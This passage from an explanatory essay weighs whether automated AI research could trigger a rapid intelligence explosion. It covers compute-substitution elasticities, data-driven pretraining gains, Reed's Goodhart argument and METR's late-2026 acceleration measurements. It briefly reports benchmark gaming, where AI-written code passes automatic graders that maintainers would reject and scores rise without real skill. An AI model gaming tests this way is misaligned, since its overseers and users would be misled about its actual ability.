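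Another commenter objected to the formula itself. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million since 2012, while human effort has grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were poor substitutes, companies would have run short of researchers long ago and had little use for more chips. They would also be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips as computing got cheaper, but they clearly aren't. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple version of the formula, but less so against a version that counts only experiments near the size of the largest models.

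He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between five-sixths and 1, and that the difference would hardly matter at first. But the difference grows with the amount of thinking. With 1,000 times as much, progress would be about 10 times as fast at the lower value and 32 times as fast at the higher one. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could do the work of 100,000 times as much training computation within a year.

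Davidson also grants in the discussion that experiments that must run one after another could slow AI research down even with plenty of chips, and none of these replies removes that limit. He doubts that it would prevent a tenfold speed-up, because AI could also make each experiment shorter and more informative. But the size of the effect depends on how many serial steps AI research contains, which he has not measured.

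### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies instead of borrowing it from factories. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. If a company buys far more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are easy to substitute. The answer depended on what they counted as the experimental input:

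| Experimental input | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Thinking can replace it, so progress has no fixed ceiling |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Thinking can't replace them at all |

(An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

Both results come from the same history. As computing power got much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is what we'd expect if it could easily replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they needed them.

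In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. They took that ratio from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption implies that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models never changed. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot, the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

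More statistics of this kind probably won't settle the matter, because the companies' staff, chips and models all grew at once. An experiment on AI research itself might settle it. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of computing power and see how much less the teams with smaller shares discover. It could also check how often a method that works in small runs keeps working in large ones. Very few companies could do this at the largest scale, because those runs take as much computing power as training a leading model.

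Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small experiment on a related question. They trained models using different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

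So much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from choosing better training text. Automated researchers could test different selections of text within the data centre, so this doesn't save the objection from experiment. But the supply of human writing is limited, and Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text can replace it. Their runs were also tiny by commercial standards. They warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of new designs was to make large runs possible.

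The mixture-of-experts problem affects these estimates too. In a software-only explosion the runs wouldn't get much bigger, so methods that help only at large scale would contribute less than they did in the past. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company finds its new algorithms 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it compares them at this year's scale, but they are only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. He guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would make the real correction small, and asks them to publish data that would test this.

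### Practice that a data centre can't supply

Suppose that AI research does speed up enormously. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this still wouldn't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields:

1. It's impossible to get good at most things without practice, and AI is no exception.
2. AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
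4. Simulation can't supply them. An AI can't tell whether it is succeeding at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some of the information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time and money.

Reed's second step is the most original. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but it has hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing these things. Training on this writing is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. Programming is the main exception, because programs are themselves text and programmers have published millions of them.

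The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its scores on its own tests without getting much better at the work. This already happens to some extent in programming. On a well-known benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

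Reed's argument is close to Kelly's about ageing, except that Reed says the library lacks the right practical skills rather than the right data.

Reed overstates the case against simulation. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. A computer can generate its own practice wherever it has the rules and a way to determine who won. Chemistry is harder because physicists know the rules but the calculations are often too large. Running a company is harder still, and Reed's argument seems right there.

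A commenter on Davidson's essay had raised a similar objection the year before, that nobody gets better at chemistry by playing with computer chips. Davidson agreed that lack of experience would hold AI back, but he thought an AI could collect more experience in under a year than a human expert gets in a lifetime. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to make one advance, a human expert might see ten of them up close, while an AI could learn from all 1,000 because its copies can share what they learn.

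This answers Reed's third step well. Once a few thousand copies have begun work, there are examples to learn from, and people also start new jobs without having practised them. But somebody still has to run the 1,000 experiments. The commenter replied that experience goes out of date as a field advances, so the AI would keep needing new experiments, and that robots and sensors take time to set up.

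Reed also doubts that automated researchers could invent a much better way of learning on the job, since they would have no realistic problems to test it on. This is less convincing, because they could test it on games, programming languages and branches of mathematics that the model had never seen. Success at these would be some evidence that the method works elsewhere, though not proof that the AI could run a restaurant.

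### How fast was AI improving in late 2026?

Several measurements from the autumn of 2026 bear on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

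METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

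dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A new method can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of its four measures of capability had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

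Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it is weak evidence about the limits that Davidson and his critics disagree about. Under the economists' formula, a doubling is possible at any elasticity above 0.5, which covers most of the values in dispute. Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, so the estimate doesn't show what AI researchers can do with a fixed number of chips. And because many of the tests have clear answers, Reed could accept the result and still doubt that the models were improving as fast at tasks without clear answers.

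METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That would be important evidence against the objection, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but the dispute about experiments is over whether it compounds.

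In November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of its models on its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

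This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models were getting cleverer seven times as fast. Companies measure this loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

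The sudden fall may also have a more ordinary cause. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from a backlog of human research. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since tried to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend when two capability indices did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

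In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with the same kind of curve for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to use it to set limits on AI development. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a company held to such a limit could try to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, or use the time to find better ways to train its models. Loss alone would not measure any of the progress from reinforcement learning.

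Counting how much code AI writes wouldn't settle the matter either, because more code might not bring proportionally more progress. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion about Anthropic, suggests that when code becomes easier to produce, people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

### Could AI get far ahead of the laboratories?

It probably could, and to some extent already has. Rentosertib, which came from 2019 software, should still be in its final trial in 2029.

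AI research still needs experiments, but they take hours or months, cost less to run as algorithms improve, and don't require patients. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a one-year drug trial would last as long as a decade of AI progress at today's rate, and the software that designed the drug would be obsolete by the time anyone knew whether the drug worked.

How much the better software could then help biology depends partly on whether Reed is right. A model that had improved only at programming and mathematics would speed up the calculations but leave most of the laboratory work unchanged. A model that had also become much better at learning from each result might need far fewer experiments, but it would have to run some to find out whether it did.

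Software can't keep improving forever on a fixed number of chips, either. Once researchers had found most of the available improvements, further progress would require more computing power, and someone would have to build the factories and power stations to supply it.
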